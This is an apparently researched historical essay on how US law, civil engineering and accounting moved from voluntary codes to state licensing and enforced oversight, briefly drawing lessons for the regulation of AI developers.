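Most states had a binding code by June 17, 1972, when police arrested five men inside the Democratic Party's offices at Washington's Watergate complex. President Nixon's aides, many of them lawyers, tried to cover up the White House's connections to the burglars. John Dean, the former White House counsel, testified to the Senate about the cover-up in June 1973. He had drawn up a list of people he thought had broken the law and put an asterisk beside each lawyer. The ABA Journal's *The Lawyers of Watergate* (2012) recounts that Dean asked himself how "so many lawyers" could have become involved.

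That list had ten asterisks, according to Rigertas. The ABA Journal's *1965-1974* reports that Dean later counted 21 lawyers among the 69 people implicated in the scandal. The lawyers included Nixon and two attorneys general. By 1976 the authorities had brought disciplinary proceedings against 29 lawyers and disbarred seven of them.

The public outcry included calls for federal regulation of lawyers. The profession responded with three training requirements, which arrived at different speeds:

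- **Ethics teaching (1974).** The ABA, which accredits law schools, required them to teach professional responsibility. Most states expect applicants to the bar to have a degree from an accredited school, so few schools could afford to refuse. By the late 1970s every law school offered a course on the subject, according to Street Law's *The Legacy of Watergate* (2020).
- **A national ethics examination (1980).** Discussions began in 1976, and about 4,000 people from six jurisdictions took the first examination four years later, according to The Bar Examiner's *NCBE Testing Milestones*. All but two US jurisdictions, Wisconsin and Puerto Rico, now require it for admission, as the Chase College of Law's *About the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination* notes.
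- **Ethics in continuing education (from the mid-1970s, state by state).** Minnesota and Iowa made continuing legal education compulsory in 1975. States added ethics hours at different times, so this step has no single national date, but nearly all had done so by 2012.

California had an ethics examination before the national one. In 1976 its supreme court suspended Donald Segretti, who had forged letters to smear Democratic candidates, and ordered him to pass the examination before he could practise again. It applied the same condition to every lawyer it suspended in future. The court admitted that it could not ensure lawyers would behave ethically, but said it could at least make sure they knew their duties.

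Watergate probably hastened the spread of compulsory ethics teaching more than it started it. Dean remembered his own ethics course as an elective worth a quarter of a credit, but Weckstein cites a survey from 1962–63 in which 77% of accredited law schools offered an ethics course and 84% of those required it. About 65% of the schools therefore had a compulsory course a decade before the scandal.

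It is less clear that the training improved anyone's conduct. Weckstein, a law school dean, doubted it. In one study he cites, students at four law schools gave ethical answers to 54.4% of questions when they arrived and 60.8% when they graduated. Practising lawyers in New York scored 52.8% on the same questions. Questionnaire answers may not predict behaviour under pressure, however. The Watergate lawyers had also committed burglary, perjury and obstruction of justice, which people know are crimes without taking an ethics course.

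Training might still have helped with less obvious questions. Dean said he had thought of Nixon personally as his client, when his client was the office of the president. Egil Krogh, who went to prison for his part in an earlier burglary, recalled that his law school ethics course had covered neither conflicts of interest nor the role of lawyers.

Changing the rules themselves took longer. The ABA set up a commission in 1977 and adopted its Model Rules in August 1983, ten years after Dean's testimony. Watergate was only one cause. Lawyers had attacked the 1969 code on other grounds, and the Justice Department was threatening antitrust action against the profession.

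The new rules also avoided the hardest question Watergate had raised. Several of Nixon's lawyers had argued at their trials that they were obliged to keep their clients' secrets, even about crimes. The commission proposed letting an organisation's lawyers disclose wrongdoing by its officers or employees, but the ABA's governing body rejected this and let lawyers resign instead. Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey and a few other states allowed disclosure anyway, and more than forty states eventually did so in some form. The ABA changed its model in 2003, a year after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had led Congress to regulate corporate lawyers directly.

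## Civil engineering: registration laws before and after disasters

Courts could discipline lawyers long before the legal profession had a code, but nobody had similar power over engineers. A state that wanted to enforce engineering standards first had to pass a statute and set up a board. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), founded in 1852, was mainly a place to learn. Its aim under its first constitution was the "professional improvement of its members" through meetings and papers, according to Hoke (2009), the society's general counsel.

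Engineers were slow to seek licensing laws. Todd (2017), a Florida engineer, writes that many railway bridges and dams failed in the decades after the Civil War, and that prominent engineers admitted the need to police unqualified practitioners but resisted legislation. They feared that qualified engineers would lose control of the profession to politics. ASCE supported the first state law, which Wyoming passed in 1907. According to *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018), ASCE otherwise opposed state licensing until 1910, when it issued a model law.

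ASCE adopted a code of ethics in 1914, after the first licensing laws had passed, so those laws can't have been a way of enforcing it. The code seems to have had little influence outside civil engineering. In 1929 C. J. Ullrich of the American Association of Engineers called engineering "the only profession today that has no established code of ethics", according to *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020), by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards. Ullrich presumably meant a code shared by every branch of engineering, and he hoped that a uniform registration law would help create one.

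### Water maps in Wyoming

Clarence Johnston became Wyoming's state engineer in 1903. Anyone who wanted to irrigate land with state water had to apply to his office for a permit and attach a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. Johnston found that lawyers, notaries and others were drawing these maps and signing them as engineers or surveyors. Their mistakes left the state with confusing records of who was using its water.

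Johnston and several colleagues drafted a bill that required engineers and surveyors to register with a state board. People who had profited from the lack of rules opposed it, but the legislature passed it in 1907. The first licence went to Charles Bellamy, an engineer and mineral surveyor (McGuirt, *The Professional Engineering Century*, 2007). Johnston later wrote of "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months. He was judging a law he had helped draft, but he saw the maps himself because they passed through his office.

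Wyoming passed its registration law without a dam or bridge collapse to prompt it. The state itself was receiving the bad work, and the official who received it could draft a remedy. That probably helps explain why a thinly populated state passed one before New York or Pennsylvania.

### How registration spread

Illinois took longer to pass a registration law. In 1908 the Western Society of Engineers began negotiating with the state's architects, who had held the exclusive right to design buildings there since 1897. Their joint plan for a state building code failed in 1913, the architects lost interest, and the engineers needed two more years of bitter debate to get a law, which covered only structural engineers. STRUCTURE magazine's *Looking Back, Looking Forward* attributes the law to the growth of Chicago's skyscrapers, which worried legislators because they were taller, more complex and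 more crowded than earlier buildings.

Florida was much faster. Its engineers held the first meeting of a state society in December 1916, partly because they thought no bill would pass without such a society. The society appointed a drafting committee in February 1917, and the bill became law in May. Todd calls it the first American law to cover every branch of engineering.

Another 18 states passed laws between 1918 and 1922, and then the pace dropped. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) counts 28 states with registration laws in 1934, 17 more between 1935 and 1940, and Montana as the last in 1947. These figures add up to only 46 of the 48 states, and the NCEES timeline dates three of the 17 laws to 1941, so the counts are approximate. On either count, the first and last laws were forty years apart.

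Engineers themselves caused some of the delay. Ullrich wrote that younger engineers favoured registration and older ones opposed it. Many of the older engineers had learned on the job or left college long ago, and doubted they could pass an examination. Others thought the laws were pointless. In *Twenty-five Dollars for Nothing at All*, Allen Rogers (1923) dismissed the laws' stated aim of safeguarding life, health and property as "Bosh!", observing that people relied on engineers' work every minute of the day and that it hardly ever killed them.

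The bridge builder David Steinman founded the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in 1934 to deal with the profession's legal and social standing rather than its technical problems. Members had to hold a licence, so the society had a strong interest in getting licensing laws passed in the states that still lacked them. NSPE says its members' efforts were partly responsible for the wave of laws that followed. This is its own account, but the timing fits, and its Texas branch did campaign for a law. Steinman said openly that registration laws were necessary both for public safety and "for the protection of the good name of the profession".

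### The St. Francis Dam

The St. Francis Dam, north of Los Angeles, collapsed shortly before midnight on March 12, 1928. The city had built it to store a year's supply of water and had finished it two years earlier. J. David Rogers, in *Brief Overview of Dam Safety Legislation in California*, puts the deaths at 430 or more. The flood was still 25 feet high when it reached Santa Paula, almost 50 miles downstream. Inspectors found that the dam stood on weak and faulted rock.

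A 1929 California law made it illegal to practise civil engineering without registering. Applicants had to take examinations, and anyone who used the title "civil engineer" without registering risked a $500 fine and three months in jail. The state licensing board's *Background Information and Overview of the Current Regulatory Program* (BPELSG, 2024) presents the law as a response to the dam failure.

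However, the campaign for registration began before the disaster. Webster's *Registration of Engineers in California* (1947) records that engineers got a registration act through the legislature in 1925, but the governor never signed it because of a clerical error. California might therefore have passed a law around 1929 even if the dam had held. But the legislature had met in 1927 without passing one, so the disaster probably did make a difference.

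It wasn't enough to defeat the bill's opponents. Mining engineers and some mechanical and electrical engineers objected strongly to any regulation, and legislators limited the bill to civil engineers. California did not register chemical, electrical, mechanical and petroleum engineers until 1947, and even then it protected only their titles. By Webster's dates, the 1947 bill had already reached the legislature 17 days before the factory explosion that Webster uses to introduce the act. The explosion, in Los Angeles that February, killed 15 people at a plant where a man posing as a chemical engineer supervised the chemicals.

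A second law of 1929 dealt with the cause of the flood more directly. Since 1917 the state engineer had reviewed plans for many dams, but cities with their own engineering departments were exempt, so Los Angeles had not needed the state's approval. The new law, dated August 14, came 17 months after the collapse and gave the state engineer authority over every non-federal dam above a certain size.

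The state used this power almost at once. In November 1929 a panel convened by the state engineer examined a 512-foot dam that Los Angeles County had begun in San Gabriel Canyon, and concluded that the county could not build it without endangering life and property. The county cancelled the contract within two weeks. By November 1931 the state had inspected 827 dams and found that about a third needed repairs or alterations.

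The popular story that disaster leads to reform fits California's dam rules better than its licensing law. The 1917 rules followed two dam failures in January 1916, and the state extended them again in 1965, less than two years after the Baldwin Hills Reservoir failed.

### The New London school

On March 18, 1937, natural gas exploded beneath a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 students and teachers. *New London School Explosion* (Fealy, 2026) explains that the district had cancelled its gas contract to save money and had a plumber tap into a company's line of leftover gas. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it leaking into the basement.

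The governor signed the Engineering Registration Act on May 28, 71 days later. It barred anyone from practising engineering, or offering to, without a licence from a new state board. According to the board's own history, which *The Texas Engineering License* (2013) reproduces, the legislature passed the act as an emergency measure because people worried that the public could not tell who was qualified.

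Texas engineers were already lobbying for a registration law. TSPE, the state branch of NSPE, was formed in May 1936 and campaigned for a bill in the 1937 legislative session. The act was Senate Bill 74, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*. The low number suggests, but does not by itself prove, that a senator filed it early in the session, before the explosion.

Texas also acted faster partly because its legislature was in session when the school exploded, whereas California's next regular session was more than nine months away when the St. Francis Dam failed. Some of the difference between 71 days in Texas and more than nine months in California is therefore due to scheduling rather than how strongly legislators felt.

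A licensing law probably would not have saved the school, since a plumber had made the connection. A separate law required companies to add a warning smell to gas sold to the public, which would have made a leak like this one much easier to notice. According to TXOGA's oil and gas industry history, *The Evolution of the Texas Railroad Commission* (2018), a legislator had introduced that bill by March 22, four days after the explosion.

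### Did disasters create engineering licences?

Engineers often say that disasters led to registration laws. Machine Design's *Does certification mean anything?* claims that it "often took a catastrophe" to persuade state legislators, and gives Texas as its example. But Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, identifies only two states where a disaster was the catalyst, California and Texas.

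Luna's article is short, and a closer search of state archives might show that a local collapse prompted another law. But the national pattern also counts against the popular claim. Many states passed laws between 1918 and 1922, years before the St. Francis Dam failed, and only a few states followed California in the five years afterwards. Seven states passed laws in 1935, two years before the New London explosion, and by the time of the explosion between 35 and 40 states had one. The many bridge and dam failures of the late nineteenth century produced no registration laws.

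Luna adds that the two laws that followed disasters passed much faster than laws elsewhere, some of which took more than four years of discussion. This comparison depends on the starting date used.

| State | First known step | Law | Wait | Disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Johnston takes office, 1903 | 1907 | About 4 years | No |
| Illinois (structural engineers) | Talks with architects, 1908 | 1915 | 7 years | No |
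| Florida | State society first meets, December 1916 | May 1917 | 5 months | No |
| California (civil engineers) | First act passes but goes unsigned, 1925 | 1929 | At least 4 years | Yes, 1928 |
| Texas | State society forms, May 1936 | May 1937 | 1 year | Yes, March 1937 |

California took no less time than Wyoming to get from the first organised effort to a registration law, and Florida took less time than either California or Texas, the two states that had disasters. Five states are too few to measure the effect of a disaster, and the starting points are not strictly comparable. But in both California and Texas, engineers were already running an organised campaign when the disaster struck, and in California they had already won over the legislature once. Without a campaign, a disaster might have led to a law on dams or gas and left engineers unlicensed.

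### What a licence required

The early boards were often weak. Indiana's could prosecute unregistered engineers but had no money to collect evidence, a common problem in other states. When Florida's board hired a deputy to look for unregistered engineers, he found about 200. Roughly half took the examination and the rest left the state. A survey in 1929 found three boards that gave only an oral examination, six that gave only a written one and eight that gave both. Most of the tests should have been easy for a recent college graduate. Texas licensed engineers on their education and experience and did not require an examination until 1992. The boards did not all use the same national examinations until 1984, according to NSPE's *Professional Regulation*.

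Some laws gave the profession a large say in who enforced them. Maryland's 1939 act, in the Maryland State Archives, required the governor to choose all five board members from candidates nominated by four engineering societies. This largely addressed the old fear that regulation would give politicians control of the profession.

A licence matters most when an engineer has to approve a design. Only a licensed engineer may sign plans, stamp them with a seal showing the engineer's name and licence number, and submit them to a public authority for approval. Consulting engineers must also hold a licence if they are in responsible charge of a project, which means that they direct the work and answer for its technical decisions. An official can reject unsealed plans without checking the calculations, and if a structure later fails, the board knows whose licence is at stake.

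Under this system, one licensed engineer can take responsibility for the work of many unlicensed ones. According to Hoke, only about a third of civil engineers held a licence in 1975. Hur and colleagues put the share at 44% in 1995 and 31% in 2012, but the two figures come from different sources and may not show a real decline. Employers generally opposed strict licensing but would accept it if they could keep using unlicensed staff for most tasks, and many states wrote an industrial exemption into their laws.

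### Compulsory continuing education

States began to consider requiring continuing education for engineers in the late 1960s, after scandals in health care and other professions had shaken public confidence in licensed practitioners. ASCE opposed the idea because its leaders doubted that seminar hours proved competence and worried that the extra burden would discourage engineers from getting licensed. In 1975 its board adopted a formal policy against making continuing education a condition of licence renewal.

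Iowa nonetheless made continuing education mandatory in 1977, seventy years after Wyoming passed the first engineering registration law. The requirement covered every licensed occupation in the state, including barbers and watchmakers, and engineers had to complete 15 hours a year. No other state followed until Alabama in the early 1990s. Several more then announced plans to do the same, and ASCE reversed its policy against mandatory continuing education in April 1994. By January 2009, 32 states had a requirement in force, but only Texas, Mississippi and Louisiana expressly required engineers to study ethics.

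According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, it invited engineers to join a voluntary six-year continuing education programme in 1995, and only about 10% did. In 2003 the legislature ordered the board to create a continuing education programme, and from January 1, 2005 engineers had to complete the training to renew an active licence.

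## Accounting: compulsory audits and the end of self-regulation

Accountants, like engineers, first asked the states for recognition, but their most important duty came from federal laws that applied to their clients. In 1933 and 1934 Congress required companies that sold securities to the public to have an independent accountant audit their financial statements, that is, check them against evidence and give an opinion on them. It then let the profession judge the quality of those audits for almost seventy years, until the energy company Enron collapsed.

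### A protected title

Accountants formed the American Association of Public Accountants in New York in 1887. Two years later it had 32 members, according to *American Institute of Accountants Is Founded* (Ragothaman, 2023). Members had to follow its rules of conduct, but it had no power over incompetent accountants who never joined. Leading accountants wanted a federal licence because the major firms worked in several states, but Congress was reluctant to intrude on the states' powers.

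New York passed the first CPA law in April 1896. The law made it a misdemeanour to use the title "certified public accountant" without a certificate from the regents of the state's university, who could revoke a certificate for "sufficient cause" after a hearing. The Banking Law Journal's *Certified public accountants. (C.P.A.)* (1896) said that accountants without the title could keep working, but predicted that they would attract no more business than a medical quack. It reported that almost every bank in the state had endorsed the bill, presumably because banks relied on borrowers' accounts when lending.

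Other states followed quickly. By July 1917 only Alabama, Mississippi, Arizona and New Mexico lacked a CPA law, according to an article from that month reprinted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Looking Back* (2005).

The last state to pass a law recognizing the CPA designation probably did so in 1921, though histories disagree. Moussalli's timeline of the profession names New Mexico's 1921 law as the last, and AICPA and NASBA's *Digest of state accountancy laws and state board regulations* (1985) lists no later first law for any of the 48 states in the Union at the time. Ragothaman gives the date as 1924. NCACPA's *Each state has passed legislation recognizing the CPA designation* gives 1923, which may include Hawaii and the District of Columbia, since both passed their laws that year.

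CPA laws took 25 years to reach every state, compared with 40 for engineering registration. One likely reason is that a law protecting a new title takes no work away from anyone.

### When states restricted the work

Louisiana and Maryland went further in 1924 and began to regulate the practice of accounting. North Carolina came third, according to NCACPA's *North Carolina passes legislation for class of certified practitioners*. Most laws of this kind stopped unlicensed people from giving opinions on financial statements and also restricted titles other than CPA, such as "public accountant". The 1985 digest records when each state first restricted these other titles, a reasonable stand-in for when it restricted the work.

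| State | CPA title protected | Other titles restricted | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 1920 | 1930 | 10 years |
| Maryland | 1900 | 1924 | 24 years |
| Missouri | 1909 | 1943 | 34 years |
| New York | 1896 | 1959 | 63 years |
| Pennsylvania | 1899 | 1976 | 77 years |

According to the digest, 47 states regulated practice by 1985, while Delaware, Kansas and Wyoming still protected only the CPA title. By the digest's dates, the median wait among the 47 was 44 years. Some of those dates may be slightly wrong. For example, the digest puts New Hampshire's first CPA law in 1921, but the state was already examining accountants in 1917.

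MOCPA, Missouri's society of CPAs, says its members thought the state's 1909 act too permissive and worked for a stricter law that put every practitioner under the state's jurisdiction. States generally let people already in business register as public accountants, much as Illinois had let experienced physicians keep practising. Most then closed the register to newcomers so that this group would eventually die out.

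### The rules of 1917

The profession's national code came after most of the CPA laws, and accountants wrote it partly to avoid federal regulation. Bankers had complained that auditors let small businesses publish misleading accounts. In 1916 Edward Hurley, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, recommended a federal bureau to check the credentials of auditors whose work went to the Federal Reserve Board. *A Reexamination of the Development of the Accounting Profession* (Sriram and Vollmers, 1997) shows from the minutes of the accountants' association that its leaders resolved to deflect this threat.

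They reorganised the association as the American Institute of Accountants, which later became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The new body set an entrance examination and gave an ethics committee power to discipline members. On April 9, 1917, its council approved the eight rules in *Rules of professional conduct* (1917). Hurley dropped his proposal, though Sriram and Vollmers think the presidential campaign and the First World War also distracted the government.

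The rules came thirty years after the first association and bound only the institute's members. The institute started with about 1,150 members, and even after it merged with a rival society in 1936, it represented only about a third of the country's accountants.

Everyone who wanted the CPA title eventually had to take the institute's examination. In 1917 the institute offered its questions to the state boards, which had been setting their own tests. Only Kansas, New Hampshire and Oregon accepted at once. Some of the other boards feared a loss of prestige, and others found legal obstacles. By 1937, 44 states used the uniform examination, and by 1952 every jurisdiction did, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Events That Shaped a Century* (2005). The institute could not make anyone take its test, but a state board could refuse a certificate to anyone who failed it. Recruiting all the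 boards took 35 years and involved no new national law.

Degree requirements spread more slowly. In 1929 New York became the first state to require a college degree for the CPA certificate, and 19 jurisdictions still did not require one in 1968, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Accounting Profession*. In 1956 a commission recommended a five-year professional degree. The AICPA adopted a version of this in 1988, when it decided to require 150 credit hours of education from people who joined after 2000. The states also made 150 hours a condition of the licence, but CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* counts about 43 that have since moved to ease the requirement.

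### Congress makes audits compulsory

Before 1933 federal law did not require public companies to have an audit, so auditors had little power over the people who hired them. George May, a leading accountant at Price Waterhouse, explained in 1915 that if an auditor was too strict, the directors could publish unaudited accounts or look for someone more amenable.

After the stock market crash of 1929, the Senate considered having government auditors examine companies' accounts. Arthur Carter, speaking for the accountants in 1933, proposed that companies hire independent accountants instead. When Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a published speech by Charles Niemeier, a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), recounts this exchange. The American Medical Association's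 1847 code had similarly left careless physicians to their own consciences.

Congress accepted the accountants' proposal. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required independent audits and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the new rules. The laws guaranteed accountants a market, though at least 85% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had regular audits by 1933. The exchange had also decided to require audits from companies that applied for a listing after July 1 of that year.

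The change in the auditor's duty was probably more important. In April 1933 one accounting firm told the exchange that audits were not for the benefit of stockholders. Under the new laws, auditors had a responsibility to investors and could be liable for failing in it. Directors could no longer threaten to do without an audit, but they could still choose and pay the auditor. An AI developer that hired its own auditor would have the same advantage.

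Congress created a nationwide audit requirement by placing a duty on companies, while most states still let anyone perform an audit. According to the digest's dates, only ten states had restricted titles other than CPA by the end of 1933.

The SEC also had the authority to set accounting rules, but it left most of this work to the profession. In 1938 it decided, by four votes to one, to accept any accounting method that had "substantial authoritative support". The institute's pronouncements on accounting were only advisory, and a large company could usually find some major firms that supported the method it preferred. Companies chose among rival methods under the SEC's policy for 35 years, until the SEC announced in December 1973 that methods contrary to the standards of a new private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, would not qualify.

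### McKesson & Robbins

The weakness of optional auditing standards became obvious in 1938, when a fraud came to light at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. Senior managers had stolen company money and hidden the theft by overstating inventory and receivables (money owed by customers) by about $20 million. The company's 1937 accounts included $18 million in fake sales.

The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had neither inspected the inventory nor asked customers to confirm their debts. The firm said in its defence that these checks were optional and that the client had told it to skip some of them. The company's president, who turned out to be at the centre of the fraud, had decided the scope of the audit. In its report of December 1940, the SEC concluded that the checks should have exposed the fraud, but it did not hold the firm accountable because the profession had not considered the checks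 mandatory. Many accountants already made them and thought them better practice, but nobody could punish a firm for leaving them out.

Bankers had wanted auditors to examine inventories and receivables carefully since at least 1914. The institute's 1918 guidance told auditors to confirm receivables only "if time permits and clients do not object". On May 9, 1939, while the SEC was still investigating McKesson & Robbins, the institute instructed auditors to verify inventories and confirm receivables. The change came about 25 years after the bankers' demands, but no more than about a year and a half after the fraud was exposed. In February 1941 the SEC backed it with a rule requiring auditors who omitted a normal procedure to say so in their report and explain why.

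Sriram and Vollmers conclude that either the public interest or self-interest could explain the institute's behaviour between 1912 and 1940. The timing of its reforms is clearer than its motives. The institute usually tightened its rules after a regulator threatened to act or a scandal embarrassed it.

### Peer review

The same thing happened in the 1970s. The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, and a huge fraud came to light at the insurer Equity Funding in 1973. The SEC found that Penn Central's auditor, Peat Marwick, had recorded in its working papers many signs that clients were deceiving investors, but had not stood up to those clients. Representative John Moss proposed a federal agency to regulate the auditors of public companies.

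The AICPA responded in 1977 with a system of self-regulation. Accounting firms that joined its SEC Practice Section agreed to periodic peer reviews, in which one firm examined the quality of another's audits. A new Public Oversight Board, whose members were not practising auditors, monitored the system. Congress did not create the agency Moss had proposed.

Joining the section was voluntary at first, though the SEC encouraged it. In the late 1980s, after another congressional investigation, AICPA members voted to require any member who audited a public company to work for a firm in the section. The heaviest penalty was exclusion from the AICPA, which did not by itself take away an accountant's state licence. The Public Oversight Board had no legal authority and got most of its money from the profession. John Burton, an SEC chief accountant, had warned at the outset that people would probably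 see peer review as "mutual back scratching".

In 25 years, no peer review of a major firm ended in an adverse or even qualified report. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, passed its review even after Enron had admitted errors in its accounts. According to Niemeier, reviewers were too quick to believe firms that called their failures isolated. They also failed to follow up on pay schemes that rewarded auditors for selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit.

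### From Enron to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron was the seventh-largest company in the United States when it announced it was restating $1 billion in earnings. It went bankrupt six weeks later. Most of the main dates after the bankruptcy come from the SEC Historical Society's *Race to Restore Confidence*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| January 17, 2002 | SEC chairman Harvey Pitt proposes a new private body to oversee auditors |
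| January 23 | All five members of the Public Oversight Board resign over Pitt's plan |
| March 14 | The Justice Department indicts Andersen for shredding Enron documents |
| April 24 | The House passes a bill by Representative Michael Oxley, 334–90 |
| May 21 | Senator Paul Sarbanes's committee cancels work on his stronger bill for lack of votes |
| June 18 | The committee approves the Sarbanes bill, 17–4 |
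| June 25 | The telephone company WorldCom admits overstating its earnings by more than $3.8 billion |
| July 15 | The Senate passes the Sarbanes bill, 97–0 |
| July 30 | President Bush signs the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |

Enron alone might not have produced such a strong law. The accounting profession supported Oxley's bill, which Democrats and investor advocates considered too weak, and almost completely opposed Sarbanes's. After his committee approved the bill, the Senate had no time for it until September, and supporters worried that public anger would fade by then. WorldCom's announcement moved the bill to the top of the calendar, and it became law 35 days later.

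Luck also played a part. In 2001 a Republican senator left his party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate and made Sarbanes chairman of the banking committee. Sarbanes replaced Phil Gramm, who championed deregulation and whose wife sat on Enron's board.

The law passed 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy, but the campaign for independent oversight was much older. Moss had proposed a federal regulator in the 1970s, and the SEC Historical Society traces the act's main ideas to thirty years of work by congressional committees and expert panels. The society therefore rejects the criticism that Congress wrote the law in haste. Like the engineers in California and Texas, the reformers were already campaigning when disaster struck.

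The act created the PCAOB, an independent, full-time board. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* lists its four main powers as requiring firms that audit public companies to register with it, inspecting their audits, setting the standards they must follow and disciplining firms that break them. Public companies fund the board through compulsory fees based on their market value, so it doesn't need donations from the firms it oversees.

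Andersen's punishment came from the criminal courts instead. After a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, the firm had to surrender its licences. Within months Andersen, which had employed 85,000 people, was closing, leaving four large accounting firms instead of five. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

### Whether self-regulation failed

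Niemeier argued that self-regulation had failed in the United States and would fail elsewhere. He blamed the reviewers' incentives, not their skill, because they were practising auditors who faced the same reviews themselves and had clients who wanted less auditing. He also thought auditors had a reason to keep their standards low, because stricter ones would expose them to more liability.

As a member of the new board, Niemeier had an interest in this conclusion, but the Public Oversight Board reached a similar one about its own system. Its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, urged Congress to replace it with an independent board, and warned that public members would struggle to control a board on which practising auditors held even a minority of seats. The lack of any adverse report on a major firm also supports Niemeier's conclusion, although it doesn't show how many bad audits peer review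 prevented by getting firms to correct mistakes privately.

Some critics think the reform was too light. To win the support of Senator Mike Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, Sarbanes agreed to keep parts of the board's inspection reports confidential. Disciplinary cases also stay secret until a firm has exhausted its appeals to the SEC. This gives firms a reason to keep litigating, and investors can wait years to learn that the board has charged their company's auditor with a violation.

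Others objected to the cost, especially of the act's requirement for annual reports on companies' internal financial controls. That objection is about how much companies should pay for reliable accounts, and it does little to justify peer review, which could be cheaper and still miss bad audits.

The board can also tighten or loosen its oversight without a new act of Congress. In June 2026 it proposed dropping some of the quality-control standards it had adopted in 2024, including a requirement for the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board was planning to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes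 investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist units to strengthen its investigations of misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

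## How long the four professions took, and what shortened the wait

Accounting took 85 years to get from a national code to a regulator with real power over auditors. Medicine, law and civil engineering made a similar change faster, though which events are equivalent is debatable. In the table below, "strong enforcement" means the first clear case in which a public authority used its powers to punish or stop bad practice. For accounting, it means the law that created an authority to do this routinely.

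| | Medicine | Law | Civil engineering | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First national code | 1847 | 1908 | 1914 | 1917 |
| First modern state law | 1877 (Illinois) | None; courts had controlled admission since colonial times | 1907 (Wyoming) | 1896 (New York) |
| Last state, or nearly the last | 1900 | 1930s (Indiana ends open admission) | 1947 (Montana) | 1921 (histories disagree) |
| First mandatory training | 1877 (diploma or examination, Illinois) | 1974 (ethics courses) | 1907 (examination, Wyoming) | 1929 (college degree, New York) |
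| First strong enforcement | 1880 (Illinois revokes licences) | 1933 (Minnesota censures a lawyer for soliciting) | 1929 (California stops an unsafe dam) | 2002 (Congress creates an audit regulator) |
| First state law to last | 23 years | No comparable figure | 40 years | 25 years |
| Code to strong enforcement | 33 years | 25 years | 15 years | 85 years |

Some of these entries are hard to compare. Some states expected lawyers to study law long before 1974, but the ethics courses were the first training in the profession's own rules that every accredited law school had to provide. State boards were testing accountants by 1917, twelve years before New York required a degree. California's dam fits the comparison least well, because the state engineer acted against a county and no engineer lost a licence.

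The professions also reached the steps in different orders. In two of the four, a state licensing law came before the national code, by seven years in engineering and 21 years in accounting. It therefore makes little sense to ask how long a code takes to become a licensing law.

The date when the last state acted can also mislead about how fast a rule spread. Law and Kim counted the states that regulated each occupation by decade. Twenty had a law for physicians by 1880 and 42 by 1890. For accountants, the count rose from three in 1900 to 21 in 1910 and 46 in 1920. Engineers were regulated in 11 states by 1920, 25 by 1930 and 40 by 1940. Half the states had therefore acted within about 13 years of the Illinois medical act, 24 years of New York's CPA law and 23 years of Wyoming's engineering law. Lawyers can't be counted this way because the date of the first law is unknown for 16 of the 48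 states.

### The start date changes the answer

Medicine took three years to reach strong enforcement counting from the Illinois act, 33 counting from the AMA's code, and at least 50 counting from the weak licences that thirteen states had by 1830. Wright argues that before the Civil War states licensed only attorneys, doctors and ship pilots for quality, and did so unevenly, while most other licences were just taxes. An early start date is therefore possible for medicine and law but not for engineering or accounting.

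The ranges for the other professions are equally wide. Law took 25 years from the ABA's Canons to Minnesota's first punishment for breaking one of them, but 68 years from Alabama's code to the order that made all the Canons binding in Minnesota. Engineering took 15 years, or 77 if we count from 1852, when civil engineers founded their national society. Accounting took 85 years from the first national code, 69 from the law that made audits compulsory, and 240 days from Enron's bankruptcy.

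Professional reform can look quick or slow depending on whether one picks the 240 days or the 85 years, so the choice of interval should depend on the question being asked. AI developers began with public pledges, so the interval from code to strong enforcement is probably the closest match to their situation. It ran from 15 to 85 years, with medicine and law at around 30. Four cases are too few for an average to mean much.

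### Occupations that never got there

These intervals also come only from professions that succeeded, so they understate the wait for occupations in general.

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, by Carollo, Hicks, Karch and Kleiner (2025, revised June 2026), gives a sense of how many cases are missing. Of the 770 occupations whose tasks they analysed, 180 were licensed in at least one state in 2020. Across 48 states, licences covered about one in six pairings of a state and an occupation. Economists and software developers are among the unlicensed occupations. In other occupations, licensing started and then stalled. Law and Kim count only nine states that licensed electricians by 1950, 14 that licensed midwives and 16 that licensed plumbers.

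Licensing laws seem to last once they pass. Carollo and colleagues found that states permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the policies in their data, and some of the repealed policies applied to trades that had almost vanished, such as horseshoeing and watchmaking. But their data start in 1870, after the states had abolished most of the early medical licences, so the low repeal rate, though good evidence about the modern period, is only weak evidence that licensing can't collapse.

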